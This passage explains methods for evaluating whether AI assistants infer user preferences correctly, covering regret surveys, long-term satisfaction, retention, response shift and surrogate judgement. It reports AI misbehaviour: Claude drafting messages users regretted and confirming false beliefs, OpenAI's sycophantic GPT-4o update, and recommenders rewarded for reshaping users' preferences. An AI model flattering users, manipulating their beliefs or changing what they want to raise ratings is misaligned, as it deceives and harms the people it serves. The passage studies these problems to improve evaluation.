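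However, how often people return a product or cancel a service depends heavily on how easy it is to do so. Free returns encourage people to order three sizes and keep one. Health-plan customers often can't switch until the next enrolment period, and by then some will have forgotten why they were unhappy. Others leave because their doctor has stopped accepting the plan. A company could cut its cancellation rate by requiring more paperwork to cancel, without inferring anyone's preference more accurately. An evaluator should compare only users who face the same rules for leaving, and ask those who leave why they did.

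### Regretting the option, the outcome or the process

Andersen and colleagues use a theory that separates regret about the chosen option, regret about how things turned out, and regret about how the person decided. The designer might say that she should have had the expensive plan, that the bill ruined her year, or that she decided in ten minutes on her phone. She may well say all three, but only the first bears directly on whether the assistant understood what she wanted.

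She may also simply wish she had not been ill. *Regret and disappointment scale* calls that disappointment, in which a person compares what happened with a better outcome that different circumstances might have produced. In regret, the comparison is with what another choice would have brought.

Existing instruments do not clearly separate regret about the outcome, the option and the process. Joseph-Williams, Edwards and Elwyn (2011), in *The importance and complexity of regret in the measurement of 'good' decisions*, examined 32 articles that had developed or used a measure of decision regret. They concluded that the instruments did not match the current understanding of regret and could not measure it comprehensively. The Decision Regret Scale, for example, averages five statements into one score. The statement about harm concerns the outcome, and the one about wisdom arguably concerns the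 process. The other three are mostly about the option, but a person may reject an option because of how it turned out.

Scoring the statements separately might not help much. Diotaiuti and colleagues gave the scale to more than 2,500 Italian students, who imagined everyday choices such as watching a film or cleaning the house. The five answers appeared to measure a single thing. Researchers normally count this as a strength, but it may also mean that someone who feels harmed by a decision rates it worse on all five statements.

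### Who the regretters are

Suppose the evaluator surveys the 1,000 health-plan users at the end of the year, and 40% of the users whose preferences the assistant misread report regret, compared with 10% of those whose preferences it read correctly.

| | Report regret | Report no regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Read correctly | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

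The regret rate is 16%, close to the true error rate of 20%, but half of the 160 users with regrets are people the assistant understood correctly, and 120 misread users have no regrets. The regret rate also responds weakly to improvement. If a better assistant misread only 100 people, 40 of them would have regrets, as would 90 of the other 900. The error rate would halve, but the regret rate would fall only from 16% to 13%.

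The 40% and 10% are made up. To measure the real values, a researcher would need cases where the true preference is known in advance, such as experiments that assign people a preference.

Research on patients suggests why users might report regret even when an AI system inferred their preferences correctly. Among the 207 radiotherapy patients whom Rühle and colleagues studied, regret was higher in those who were less satisfied with their care, had less support from other people, or were more depressed. Dissatisfaction with care and lack of support still predicted regret after the researchers controlled for other factors. An assistant with many users who lack support could therefore seem worse at inferring preferences than it is, and a friendlier help desk might lower the regret rate without changing the assistant's inferences.

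Regret scores may also vary with temperament. Diotaiuti and colleagues found higher scores among students who preferred to decide by careful reasoning, and lower scores among those who decided spontaneously.

Letting an assistant make the choice could also lower the rate of reported regret. Sugden has argued that the strength of regret depends partly on how responsible people feel for a choice, and someone who let the assistant decide may blame the assistant, or nobody. The evidence is mixed. Some studies of men with prostate cancer found less regret among those who took less part in the decision, but Rühle and colleagues found more. Until the evidence is clearer, an evaluator should be careful about comparing regret rates between an assistant that offers options and one that makes the choice itself.

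### Bad luck and hindsight

In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of other people's decisions under uncertainty, some medical and some about money. The students knew everything the decision-maker had known, and how things had turned out. They rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the outcome was good. The students whom the researchers asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but outcomes affected theirs. Psychologists call this outcome bias.

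People seem to judge their own decisions in a similar way. In Andersen and colleagues' study, people whose relative or friend had died or become severely disabled within six months scored about 10 points higher on the regret scale than the rest. What happened later could not have affected how well they had understood the patient's wishes. But families of the sickest patients may also have faced harder decisions, so outcome bias may not explain the whole difference. All the factors in the analysis together accounted for only about 6% of the variation in regret.

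In the insurance example, suppose 500 of the 800 users whose preferences the assistant inferred correctly are on the cheap plan. In an ordinary year, 100 of those 500 have large bills, and 60 of them regret their plan. Of the other 700 users, 20 also regret their plan, which brings the total to 80. If a severe flu season doubles the number of large bills, the total will rise to nearly 140, even though the assistant inferred all 800 users' preferences correctly.

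The colorectal screening study avoided this problem by asking people about regret before they knew their results. An evaluator could likewise ask users about their health plans in the first few weeks, but some users discover what they bought only when they use it. Two weeks after signing up, the designer still misunderstands the deductible, so she has no regret to report unless the survey first explains the terms.

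Hindsight bias distorts people's memory of what they expected. In 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the probability of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow, and later asked them to recall their estimates. People tended to remember assigning higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. A user with a broken leg may sincerely say that she always expected a big bill and that any sensible assistant would have noticed. The evaluator can compare this with her estimate from January if it was recorded then.

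Regret also depends on what people imagine they have missed. PsyPost's *New psychology research uncovers a hidden source of regret* (2022) describes an experiment in which people chose between photographs of faces. Those who saw only a blurred version of the other face regretted their choice more than those who saw it clearly. They also expected the blurred face to be more attractive than people who saw it clearly found it. A user who has forgotten the terms of the expensive plan may imagine that it covers everything. Restating the terms of both plans should help. Telling her what each would have cost her this year is riskier, because it draws attention to the outcome.

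### When the evaluator asks

Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec found in the 1990s that people tend to regret their actions more in the short term, but their failures to act more when they look back over longer periods. Suppose an assistant advises half its users to switch health plans and the other half to stay put, and misreads the preferences of the same share of each group. In a survey of regret after a week, it might appear to misread more of the users it told to switch, while in a survey after several years it might appear to misread more of those it told to stay.

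In studies of prostate cancer, reported regret can vary a lot with when patients are asked, and the variation is hard to interpret. Hilger and colleagues compared men who had surgery or radiotherapy with men under active surveillance, where doctors monitor the cancer and put off treatment. Under surveillance, 41% of men had at least some regret at six months, 24% at twelve and 32% at eighteen. Among the treated men, the figures were 51%, 48% and 55%.

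The surveillance figures come from fewer than 50 men each time, so some of the change may be due to chance. The groups also changed, because Hilger and colleagues classified the men by the treatment they had received up to each survey. Over the eighteen months, the surveillance group shrank from 100 to 58 while the treated group grew from 76 to 102. A man who regretted surveillance could have surgery and move to the treated group, which would make surveillance look better even if nobody had changed his mind about it.

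Other studies have found differing patterns of regret. Goldberg (2017), in *Longitudinal assessment of health related quality of life and decisional regret*, describes research in which regret was similar across treatments a month after surgery but later became higher among treated men than among those under surveillance. Medical Xpress (2017) describes a study of 652 men at a clinic where several kinds of specialist saw each patient. Regret stayed low for three years and did not differ significantly between treatments. The clinic may have prepared its patients better for side effects, but comparing the studies cannot establish that.

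Hilger and colleagues also found that men who had felt short of time when choosing were more likely to have regrets at eighteen months, but the link was not statistically significant at twelve months. They suggest that men may at first expect side effects to pass, and regret a hurried decision only once they realise the effects will last. A survey of insurance customers could similarly miss regret if customers answer it while they still hope to win an appeal against a bill. An evaluator comparing two assistants should survey both groups of users at the same interval after the decision, preferably more than once.

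### Coming to like the wrong plan

Some users whose preferences the system misread never report regret because they grow to like the plan they got. In 1956, Jack Brehm asked people to rate household products, choose between two of them, and rate them all again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen product and fall for the rejected one. Many psychologists took this as evidence of after-choice rationalisation, in which people adjust their preferences to justify their choices.

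In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen proved that this experiment would show the same pattern even if nobody's preferences changed. They assumed only that ratings are imprecise and that people's choices at least partly reflect their preferences.

Suppose 200 users each rate two health plans 6 out of 10. Random error in these ratings hides their true preferences: 100 users value the cheap plan at 7 and the expensive one at 5, and the other 100 value them the other way round. Each user then chooses a plan, and 80% pick the one they truly prefer. When they rate the plans again, the chosen plan will average 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.6 and the rejected plan 5.4, if the new errors cancel out. This 1.2-point gap appears even though no user's preferences have changed, because the choices depend on true preferences that random error hid in the first ratings.

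Chen and Risen confirmed this by having some participants rate the options twice before choosing between them. The option they later chose still rose in the second rating relative to the one they rejected, and the choice could not have caused the change because it had not yet been made.

People may still rationalise their choices. Johansson and colleagues' experiment with swapped photographs is better evidence of this, because the experimenters decided at random which choices to swap. But a company whose customers rate their health plans more highly after enrolment can't tell from the ratings alone whether the customers have talked themselves into liking the plans or the first survey was imprecise.

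Even lasting, sincere satisfaction may be weak evidence that the original decision was good. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman made this point in 2009 about the reasoning "I'll be glad I did it, so I should do it". A fourteen-year-old who has a baby will probably love the child and be glad she had it, but it doesn't follow that having a baby at fourteen was a good idea. Her gladness is reasonable, but it depends on an attachment that exists only because of the decision. If she had waited and had a different child at thirty, she would probably have been glad of that instead.

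The same could be true of advice from an AI system. Suppose an assistant wrongly concludes that a user wants adventure and persuades him to move to Lisbon, where he meets his future wife. He is delighted that he went, but the assistant still misunderstood him. Harman's argument is a good reason not to judge inferences by later endorsement when a decision shapes what a person goes on to love, though a defender of that standard might reply that the user's present view is the right one to use. The argument matters much less for insurance, since few people become attached to the terms of a policy.

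Regret can also mislead in the other direction. In *The Role of Regret in Medical Decision-making*, McQueen asks whether the chance that a patient will later regret a treatment is a good reason for doctors to advise against it or withhold it. A patient can have excellent reasons to want an operation and still regret it afterwards. People sometimes recognise that their choice was reasonable at the time, even though they wish they had chosen differently.

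### Regret in conversations with Claude

The largest study of regret after AI advice is *Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026). They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for cases in which the assistant might lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not their own, or to actions that conflicted with their values, and for signs that this had actually happened.

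About 270 conversations, or 0.018%, showed signs of actions that conflicted with the user's values. In one group of roughly 50, people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, often to partners, former partners or relatives. Many said they immediately regretted it. Some said "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720. In another group of roughly 50, people had come to believe elaborate conspiracies or that someone they were attracted to had hidden feelings. Some then ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Most said they still believed and expressed no regret.

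This contrast partly reflects how the researchers found the cases. They treated regret as a sign that someone had acted against their values, whereas for false beliefs they looked for signs such as actions based on the belief. A user who sent a message, disliked it and said nothing would not have counted, so the study can't be used to estimate what share of people regret sending messages written by an AI. The lack of regret among people with false beliefs is more informative, and fairly easy to explain, because someone who still believes the story has no reason to be sorry.

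Some senders may also have regretted the result more than the wording, since many of the messages led to rejection, blocking or worse arguments. "It wasn't me" is much closer to a complaint about misinference, because it means the message expressed something the sender did not want to express.

The researchers examined each conversation separately. If a user regretted a message the next morning and said so only in a new conversation or to a friend, the researchers could not connect the regret with the advice. Sharma and colleagues therefore regard their figures as probable lower bounds. They found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements in that week's conversations, but say this may also be due to the method, since people can take years to notice such a change in themselves.

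They also looked at more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their values, but again the researchers had used regret to identify many of those cases.

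The ratings apply to whole conversations, users choose whether to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Still, if users had noticed and disliked this kind of influence, it should have lowered the ratings. A developer who counted each thumbs-down as a wrong inference would miss most users who were pleased to have a false belief confirmed.

Training on ratings may not correct the problem. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to lead an assistant to take over the user's judgement. The model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the share of chosen replies that took over the user's judgement changed little.

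### Better questions about regret

An evaluator who wants to detect misinference should avoid a general regret score and ask about the option directly. These questions might all go to a health-plan customer:

| Question | What the answer mainly reflects |
|---|---|
| Did this plan do you a lot of harm? | How the year turned out |
| Did you feel rushed when you chose? | How she decided |
| Would you choose this plan again? | Everything she has learned since, including her bills |
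| Given only the terms and odds as they stood in January, which plan would you have wanted? | Her informed preference on the day of the choice |
| What, if anything, did the assistant misunderstand about what mattered to you? | Misinference, if she noticed it |

The question about January is the most useful. It is essentially the informed question from the earlier follow-up letter. Hindsight can still affect the answer, so the evaluator should restate the odds. The question about misunderstanding helps distinguish a wrong inference from a change of mind.

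It is also better not to begin with the word "regret". *Unexpected outcomes of measuring decision regret* (2022) describes a study of decisions about breast cancer surgery in which asking about regret caused a patient to feel it. In Rühle and colleagues' study, 29 of 200 patients said answering the regret scale distressed them considerably.

Suppose the evaluator asks the 160 regretters the last two questions in the table. Of the 80 whom the assistant misread, 60 say they would have wanted the other plan in January and describe a misunderstanding. So do 10 of the 80 whom it read correctly, perhaps because a bad year has changed how they remember the conversation. The evaluator now has 70 flagged users, 86% of whom the assistant misread, compared with 50% before. Developers could learn a lot from reading those 70 conversations. But the check now catches only 60 of the 200 misread users, or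 30%, because it misses 20 who have regrets and all 120 who have none. To look for those 120, the evaluator has to ask contented users about January too.

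## Following satisfaction over months and years

A regret survey at the end of the year misses users who were unhappy in March but have since gotten used to their health plan, and users who left the company and never received the survey. An evaluator might find both groups by asking the same people how satisfied they are at several points, starting before the recommendation.

Repeated ratings also show whether a good first impression lasts. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the internal workings of one language model to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, and randomly assigned people to them. After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11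 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. Developers often train chatbots on ratings of single conversations, which in this case would have exaggerated how much people like warmth in the long run.

### Planning the follow-up

For the health plans, the evaluator should ask the user, before she sees the recommendation, how satisfied she is with her current plan, what matters to her and how likely she thinks a large bill is. Without this baseline, a user who rates everything 5 out of 10 looks badly served, and a cheerful user looks well served. The evaluator could then survey her after one month, when few people have had a large bill, and again after six and twelve months. With only one later survey, the evaluator couldn't tell a lasting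 change from a bad week.

The evaluator also needs a comparison group, because satisfaction can change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the inferences. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports an experiment in which people used a chatbot over several sessions. Some had a chatbot personalised using either its memory or a survey, while a control group had one that was not personalised. Everyone found the chatbot more useful over time, and personalisation did not speed this up. A developer who had tested only the personalised versions might have attributed the whole rise to personalisation. Results from the first session alone would also have been misleading. People with a personalised chatbot were initially less inclined to take its advice than the control group, but those in the survey condition later caught up, though the statistical evidence for this is thin.

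Suppose satisfaction among the assistant's users rises from 6.5 to 7.3 out of 10 over the year. If it rises from 6.5 to 7.1 among people randomly assigned a plain table of plans instead, the assistant accounts for only 0.2 of the 0.8-point rise.

Even then, the 0.2 points don't show how many users the assistant misread. No score separates the users it misread from those it understood, and a user it understood can still be unhappy with how long her insurer takes to pay. Each survey should therefore also repeat the regret survey's question about which plan the user would have wanted in January.

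### When dissatisfied users leave

Suppose half of the 200 misread users leave the company within the year, along with a tenth of the 800 whom the assistant read correctly. That leaves 100 misread users and 720 others, so the misread share falls from 20% of the original group to about 12% of the 820 who still answer surveys.

Average satisfaction also rises. If misread users always rate their plan 5 and everyone else rates theirs 8, the average starts at 7.4 and ends at 7.6, although nobody has changed their rating. The company could easily mistake this for users coming to like their plans more.

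The missing errors are the 100 people the assistant had misread among the 180 who left (56%). As with the users who ignored the follow-up letter, the evaluator needs to reach only a random sample. If interviews with 60 of them showed that the assistant had misread 33 (55%), the evaluator would estimate that it had misread 99 of the 180. Adding the 100 misread users who stayed would bring the estimated share of misread users back to 20%.

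A good study keeps surveying people after they stop using the service. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with artificial characters. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey, including 108 who had quit the service. Because the study included people who had quit, it could show that those who had used the chatbots most intensively at the start were the most likely to still be using them. But 743 people did not answer the second survey, and statistical corrections can't fully make up for the missing answers.

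### Why people come back

Companies can measure retention, the share of users who return, without asking them. High retention may suggest long-run satisfaction, since people presumably don't keep going back to something they dislike, but it doesn't measure satisfaction directly.

In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked people who had just been shown a video how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. They collected about 64,000 answers in 18 countries. A model using people's past behaviour and other data predicted with 78% accuracy whether they would return the next day. Adding the answers to this question raised its accuracy to 83%, but adding answers from another survey, which asked "Was this video worth your time?", left it at 78%.

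A question about returning predicts returns better than a question about value, as one would expect. Once the researchers knew how someone usually behaved, learning whether that person thought the video was worthwhile didn't help them predict whether the person would return. This is a reason to be cautious about using retention to measure satisfaction.

Bakhshi and colleagues then trained a model to predict the answers about returning and used it to rank videos in a 14-day experiment. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, and people marked videos "not interested" 2.6% less often. The paper gives these changes as percentages in one place and as percentage points in another. The drop in "not interested" marks suggests that people liked the new ranking a little better. The researchers acknowledge that next-day returns and a two-week experiment can't establish that the ranking was good for people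 in the longer run.

People return to a service for many reasons, such as habit, boredom or having friends who use it. Others leave because the service worked, like someone who finds a job through a recruitment site. Retention and cancellation also depend on how easy it is to leave.

Kirk and colleagues found that wanting to use a chatbot and liking it don't always increase together. Each week they asked participants how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and treated sadness as a sign of wanting more. Over the month, wanting and liking both increased for 45% of participants, but 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. This second pattern was more common with the warm versions, which didn't improve people's emotional or social health any more than the cold ones did.

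Zhang and colleagues likewise found that people who kept using AI companions heavily tended to report lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with other people. The links were weak, and the researchers measured later use, time with others and later well-being in the same survey. Some people may have turned to chatbots because they were already isolated. In either case, an evaluator who relied on retention would have counted these people as well served.

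### The sycophantic ChatGPT update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to release a sycophantic model. It had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an additional training signal. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company trusted the users and released it.

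In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That would help if people tire of flattery, as Kirk and colleagues' participants tired of warmth, but OpenAI withdrew the update too quickly for anyone to find out whether they do. Someone who has spent six months hearing that their business plan is brilliant may be very satisfied with the assistant, at least until the business fails. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they adopted false beliefs, which is a reason to doubt that satisfaction would fall on its own.

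### When the scale changes

If a health-plan user rates her satisfaction 7 in January and 7 in December, her satisfaction may still have changed, because she may no longer mean the same thing by 7.

Researchers call this response shift. *The measurement of response shift in patients with advanced prostate cancer* traces the idea to research on education in the 1970s. G. S. Howard and colleagues pointed out that comparing people's self-ratings before and after a course assumes they use the same internal standard both times, but the course may change that standard.

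*The Role of Response-Shift in Studies Assessing Quality of Life Outcomes* distinguishes three kinds of response shift, each of which could affect the user's 7. The first is recalibration, which is purely a measurement problem. After a hospital bill bankrupts her sister, she may give a 7 to any plan that pays out at all. The second is reprioritisation, which is a real change in what she wants. After having a baby, she may care less about the premium and more about protection. The third is reconceptualisation, in which her idea of a satisfactory plan changes, perhaps from a cheap one in January to one that settles claims without an argument by December.

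People can also adapt to hard circumstances and truly feel better. In 1999, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger used the term "disability paradox" for the finding that many people with serious disabilities report a much better quality of life than outsiders expect. These people may have found new sources of satisfaction, or they may be using the scale differently, and it's impossible to tell which from the rating alone.

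A comparison group helps if both groups' standards change by the same amount. But *Implications of response shift for micro-, meso-, and macro-level healthcare decision-making* points out that two treatments can cause different response shifts. An assistant that constantly tells users how bad other plans are might teach them to be satisfied with less.

### Asking people to re-rate the past

The usual way to look for response shift is the then-test, in which people rate their earlier situation again by their present standard. McPhail and Haines (2010), in *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, illustrate it with an imaginary patient called Bill. Six months ago he rated his health 3 out of 10, and now he rates it 5, an apparent improvement of 2 points. When his doctor asks how he would now rate his health back then, he says 9, which would mean his health has declined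 by 4 points.

Unfortunately, Bill has forgotten how anxious he was. He thinks he gave himself a 6 at the time. McPhail and Haines treat the 3-point difference between this and his real answer as recall bias, and add it back:

adjusted change = (rating now − then-test) + (remembered rating − original rating)

For Bill, this gives (5 − 9) + (6 − 3) = −1.

McPhail and Haines tried this adjustment with 101 older patients who had spent a median of 38 days in hospital. Before the adjustment, the then-test and the ordinary before-and-after comparison disagreed by enough to matter clinically for 83% of patients. Afterward, the share fell to 8%. They concluded that recall bias could account for much of the disagreement.

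The result may be weaker evidence about memory than it seems. Rearranging the formula shows that the adjusted change equals the ordinary change plus the difference between the remembered rating and the then-test, so the two changes must be identical if a patient gives the same answer to both questions. The patients answered the questions one after the other, and their average answers were close, at 47.5 for the remembered rating and 45.7 for the then-test. Their original ratings had averaged 63.2. They may have misremembered those ratings, as McPhail and Haines believe, or they may have understood both questions to mean "How were you when you came in?"

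Interviews suggest that people struggle with then-test questions. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015), in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, had 24 cancer patients think aloud while answering questions before and after radiotherapy. Patients often used different standards of comparison for the then-test and for the rating of the present they had just given, although the then-test depends on these being the same. The standards differed more often between those two answers (83 times) than between the original ratings and the later ones (70 times). Patients considered the same period as before and described it in a similar way in only 60 of 162 then-test answers. One man, asked how treatment had affected his social life in the week before his first interview, described his life before his diagnosis.

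Memory errors can also depend on how people are doing. In *Conventional and retrospective change in health-related quality of life of trauma patients*, patients with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress tended to remember their earlier ratings as lower than they had been. Insurance customers who have had a stressful year might similarly misremember how they felt in January.

An evaluator can avoid relying on memory by repeating a fixed question in every survey. For example, the evaluator could describe the same imaginary customer each time, with the same plan and bills, and ask how satisfied that customer should be. If users rate the imaginary customer 5 in January and 7 in December, their standards have probably fallen. The evaluator can also ask about events, such as whether the user has put off seeing a doctor because of the cost. People can forget events too, but a yes-or-no answer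 doesn't depend much on how they use a ten-point scale.

### Being content with too little

Some people are satisfied because they have stopped wanting what they can't have. The philosopher Jon Elster called these adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster was concerned with changes that happen without people noticing, and did not object to people deliberately learning to live within their means. He thought the unnoticed changes would tend to reverse if the missing option became available, unlike changes that come from learning something.

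The economist Amartya Sen argued that deprived people's satisfaction is a poor guide to how well they are doing. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with fewer than 3% of the widows, even though widows were particularly deprived. Martha Nussbaum described women in a village in Andhra Pradesh who were malnourished and lacked reliable clean water, but apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. She concluded that a society should judge how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be, rather than by how satisfied they feel.

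A user who has only had poor insurance may be content with a plan that covers very little. An assistant that infers she wants minimal cover is right about her present choice, but it may be wrong by the informed standard, because she might want more if she knew what good cover was like and that she could afford it.

Calling someone's preference adaptive can also be a way of ignoring it. The philosopher Uma Narayan objected that outsiders often treat women in traditional communities as dupes when the women are making sensible bargains under unfair conditions. A user with little money may fully understand both plans and still pick the cheaper one because she needs the $3,000 for rent. The evaluator should find out whether more information or more money would change her choice. There is reason to doubt the assistant's inference about what she wants now only if more information would change it.

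### When the system changes the user

Training an AI system to satisfy its users may reward it for changing what they want, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. Poverty and custom also change what people want, but not in order to raise a satisfaction score.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with Bob, who doesn't want a recommender to show him conspiracy theories. If it does so anyway, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. Bob's original self scores the first conspiracy video at −100, and his new self scores each later one at +100. If the system adds up these scores, converting him gives a positive total from the third video onwards. An evaluator following his satisfaction over a year would see a brief dip and then a lasting improvement.

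Having a different version of Bob judge creates other problems. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences should count, and five of them show the range.

| Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at the start | The system can hold people to views they would have outgrown. |
| The person at each moment | The system can gain by making people easier to please. |
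| The person at the end | The system can change people in any way that they will later approve of. |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The system gets no credit for helping people develop in ways they otherwise wouldn't, as a good therapist might. |
| Every version of the person the system could bring about | The only acceptable action may be to do nothing. |

A system judged by a person's original preferences may still change those preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then finds he hates the life, but by his original preferences the assistant should keep pushing him to write.

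These cases are invented, so they show what a scoring rule would reward, not how often real systems manipulate people. Some experiments have found evidence of milder effects. Kirk and colleagues found that after a month, participants who used the warm chatbots were about 6 points out of 100 more interested in seeking AI companionship in future than participants who used the cold ones. A single conversation had no clear effect a month later. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients had access to a health chatbot around the time of a medical visit. Three to six months later, they were seeing doctors as often as patients who had never had access, but there was still an effect on the tests they received. They may have kept consulting other AI tools, or one encounter may have changed what they asked their doctors for.

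Either way, if an evaluator asks such patients what they want six months later, the system may have influenced the answer.

### Taking the system away

Researchers can investigate such influence by taking the system away from a random group of users for a while and then asking everyone what they want. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) did this with Facebook in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, where one group of users deactivated their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections.

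People who deactivated Facebook for the experiment spent more time with family and friends, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported higher well-being than people who kept their accounts. After the experiment, they used Facebook much less and valued it less. Allcott and colleagues suggest that conventional measures of how much Facebook benefits people may therefore be too high. An evaluator who surveyed only current users would have missed this, because those users had no recent experience of life without Facebook.

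A withdrawal experiment solves only part of the problem. Four weeks may break a habit, but it won't undo years of influence on someone's tastes or politics. Going without something can also change people's preferences, and some may talk themselves into believing they never needed it. The experiment also tested what happens when one person leaves while most of their friends stay, which may be quite different from everyone leaving. People who agree to give up a service for a month may also be less attached to it than those who refuse.

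The evaluator can't take back advice on a one-off decision like choosing insurance. But at the next enrolment period, the evaluator could have a random half of the users choose again without the assistant, from a table of terms and odds. The table should not mark their current plan, and nobody should be re-enrolled automatically. If many more people change plans in this group than among those who use the assistant again, its advice may be keeping users in plans they wouldn't choose unaided. But the table might also mislead people, so the difference alone doesn't show which choices were right.

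### Should the earlier or the later self judge?

The case for the earlier self is that she asked for the advice and the system had not yet influenced her. If later approval were enough, a system could excuse almost anything by persuading the user to accept it afterwards. The case for the later self is that she knows how things turned out and has to live with the result. Someone who reluctantly started exercising on an assistant's advice, and now loves it, would find it odd if the evaluator counted only her original reluctance. But as with Harman's teenage mother, being glad of a decision doesn't show that it was a good one.

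Kanwal and Tran propose a compromise that includes a test they call reflective endorsement. The person looks back at the end of a chosen period, and the system passes if their dissatisfaction with the whole course of events is below a set limit. On its own, this test would let the system win approval by changing the person, so they also limit how far and how fast it may shift someone's preferences, compared with what would have happened under a reference such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. They also require that the system not make people's factual beliefs less accurate.

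The combination is sensible, but so far it is only a mathematical sketch. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure dissatisfaction, which parts of the past the person may imagine changing, and how to combine the person's immediate wants with deeper values. The length of the period also matters, because someone may endorse a decision after one year and reject it after five. Kanwal and Tran also accept that no intervention is a poor baseline where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, so the problem of adaptive preferences remains.

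For the health plans, we have already chosen as our standard the user's informed preference on the day of the choice, in January. Her satisfaction in December is useful only as evidence of that preference. Choosing between January and December is much harder for an AI companion that someone talks to every day. In that case, the evaluator can ask the user at both times and report where the answers differ. Suppose that in January, 1,000 people read a description of how a typical user spends the evening after a year with the companion, and say whether they would approve of living that way. They answer again in December, after a year of use.

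| | Approve in December | Do not approve in December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in January | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| Did not approve in January | 450 | 250 | 700 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Approval is 30% if users' earlier selves judge and 70% if their later selves do. Both selves approve in only 250 cases. The evaluator could also ask a randomly chosen group who never got the companion the same question. If approval in that group rises from 30% to 35%, the companion accounts for about 35 points of the 40-point rise among its users.

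The users who changed their minds may have discovered something good they couldn't have imagined in January, or they may have grown dependent. To help tell which, the evaluator could take the companion away from a random half of them for a month, then ask both halves again. If most of those who lost it still approve, their later view deserves more weight. If their approval falls well below that of the users who kept it, it probably depended on continued use.

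## Asking someone else what the user wants

Every check so far requires the user to answer a question or make a choice. An unconscious patient cannot do either, and a company with millions of recommendations to check cannot ask users about each one. In such cases, an evaluator may turn to a stand-in, a person or AI model that judges what the user wants. Relatives do this in hospitals, and paid annotators can do it for recommender systems.

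A stand-in's verdict is another guess about the user's preference, so it needs testing too. Researchers usually do this with users who can still speak for themselves, asking each user what she would choose and separately asking the stand-in to predict her answer. The wording matters because some stand-ins answer a different question. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made medical decisions for someone else. Five said they had gone by the patient's best interests, not by what the patient would have chosen.

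### How well relatives predict

Most of the evidence is about life-saving treatment. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs, each made up of a patient and a surrogate, usually a relative. In one scenario, patients imagined being in a coma after a stroke and said whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped. Surrogates predicted the patients' answers correctly about 68% of the time.

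Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than the next of kin. More surprisingly, surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand did no better either. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) lists more mixed results. In one study of 300 pairs, surrogates who had talked with the patient in detail had nearly twice the odds of predicting correctly. In a survey of 2,750 pairs, discussion was associated with fewer "don't know" answers but not with fewer mistakes. Perhaps a general conversation about not wanting to be a burden doesn't help a surrogate much in predicting whether the patient would want antibiotics for pneumonia.

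Some errors may also arise because the user and the stand-in picture the situation differently. Clayton and colleagues include an experiment in which some surrogates watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia and others only heard a description. All of those who saw the video predicted correctly, compared with a third of the others. The experiment had only 14 pairs, so the evidence is weak, but giving the user and the stand-in the same concrete description is easy.

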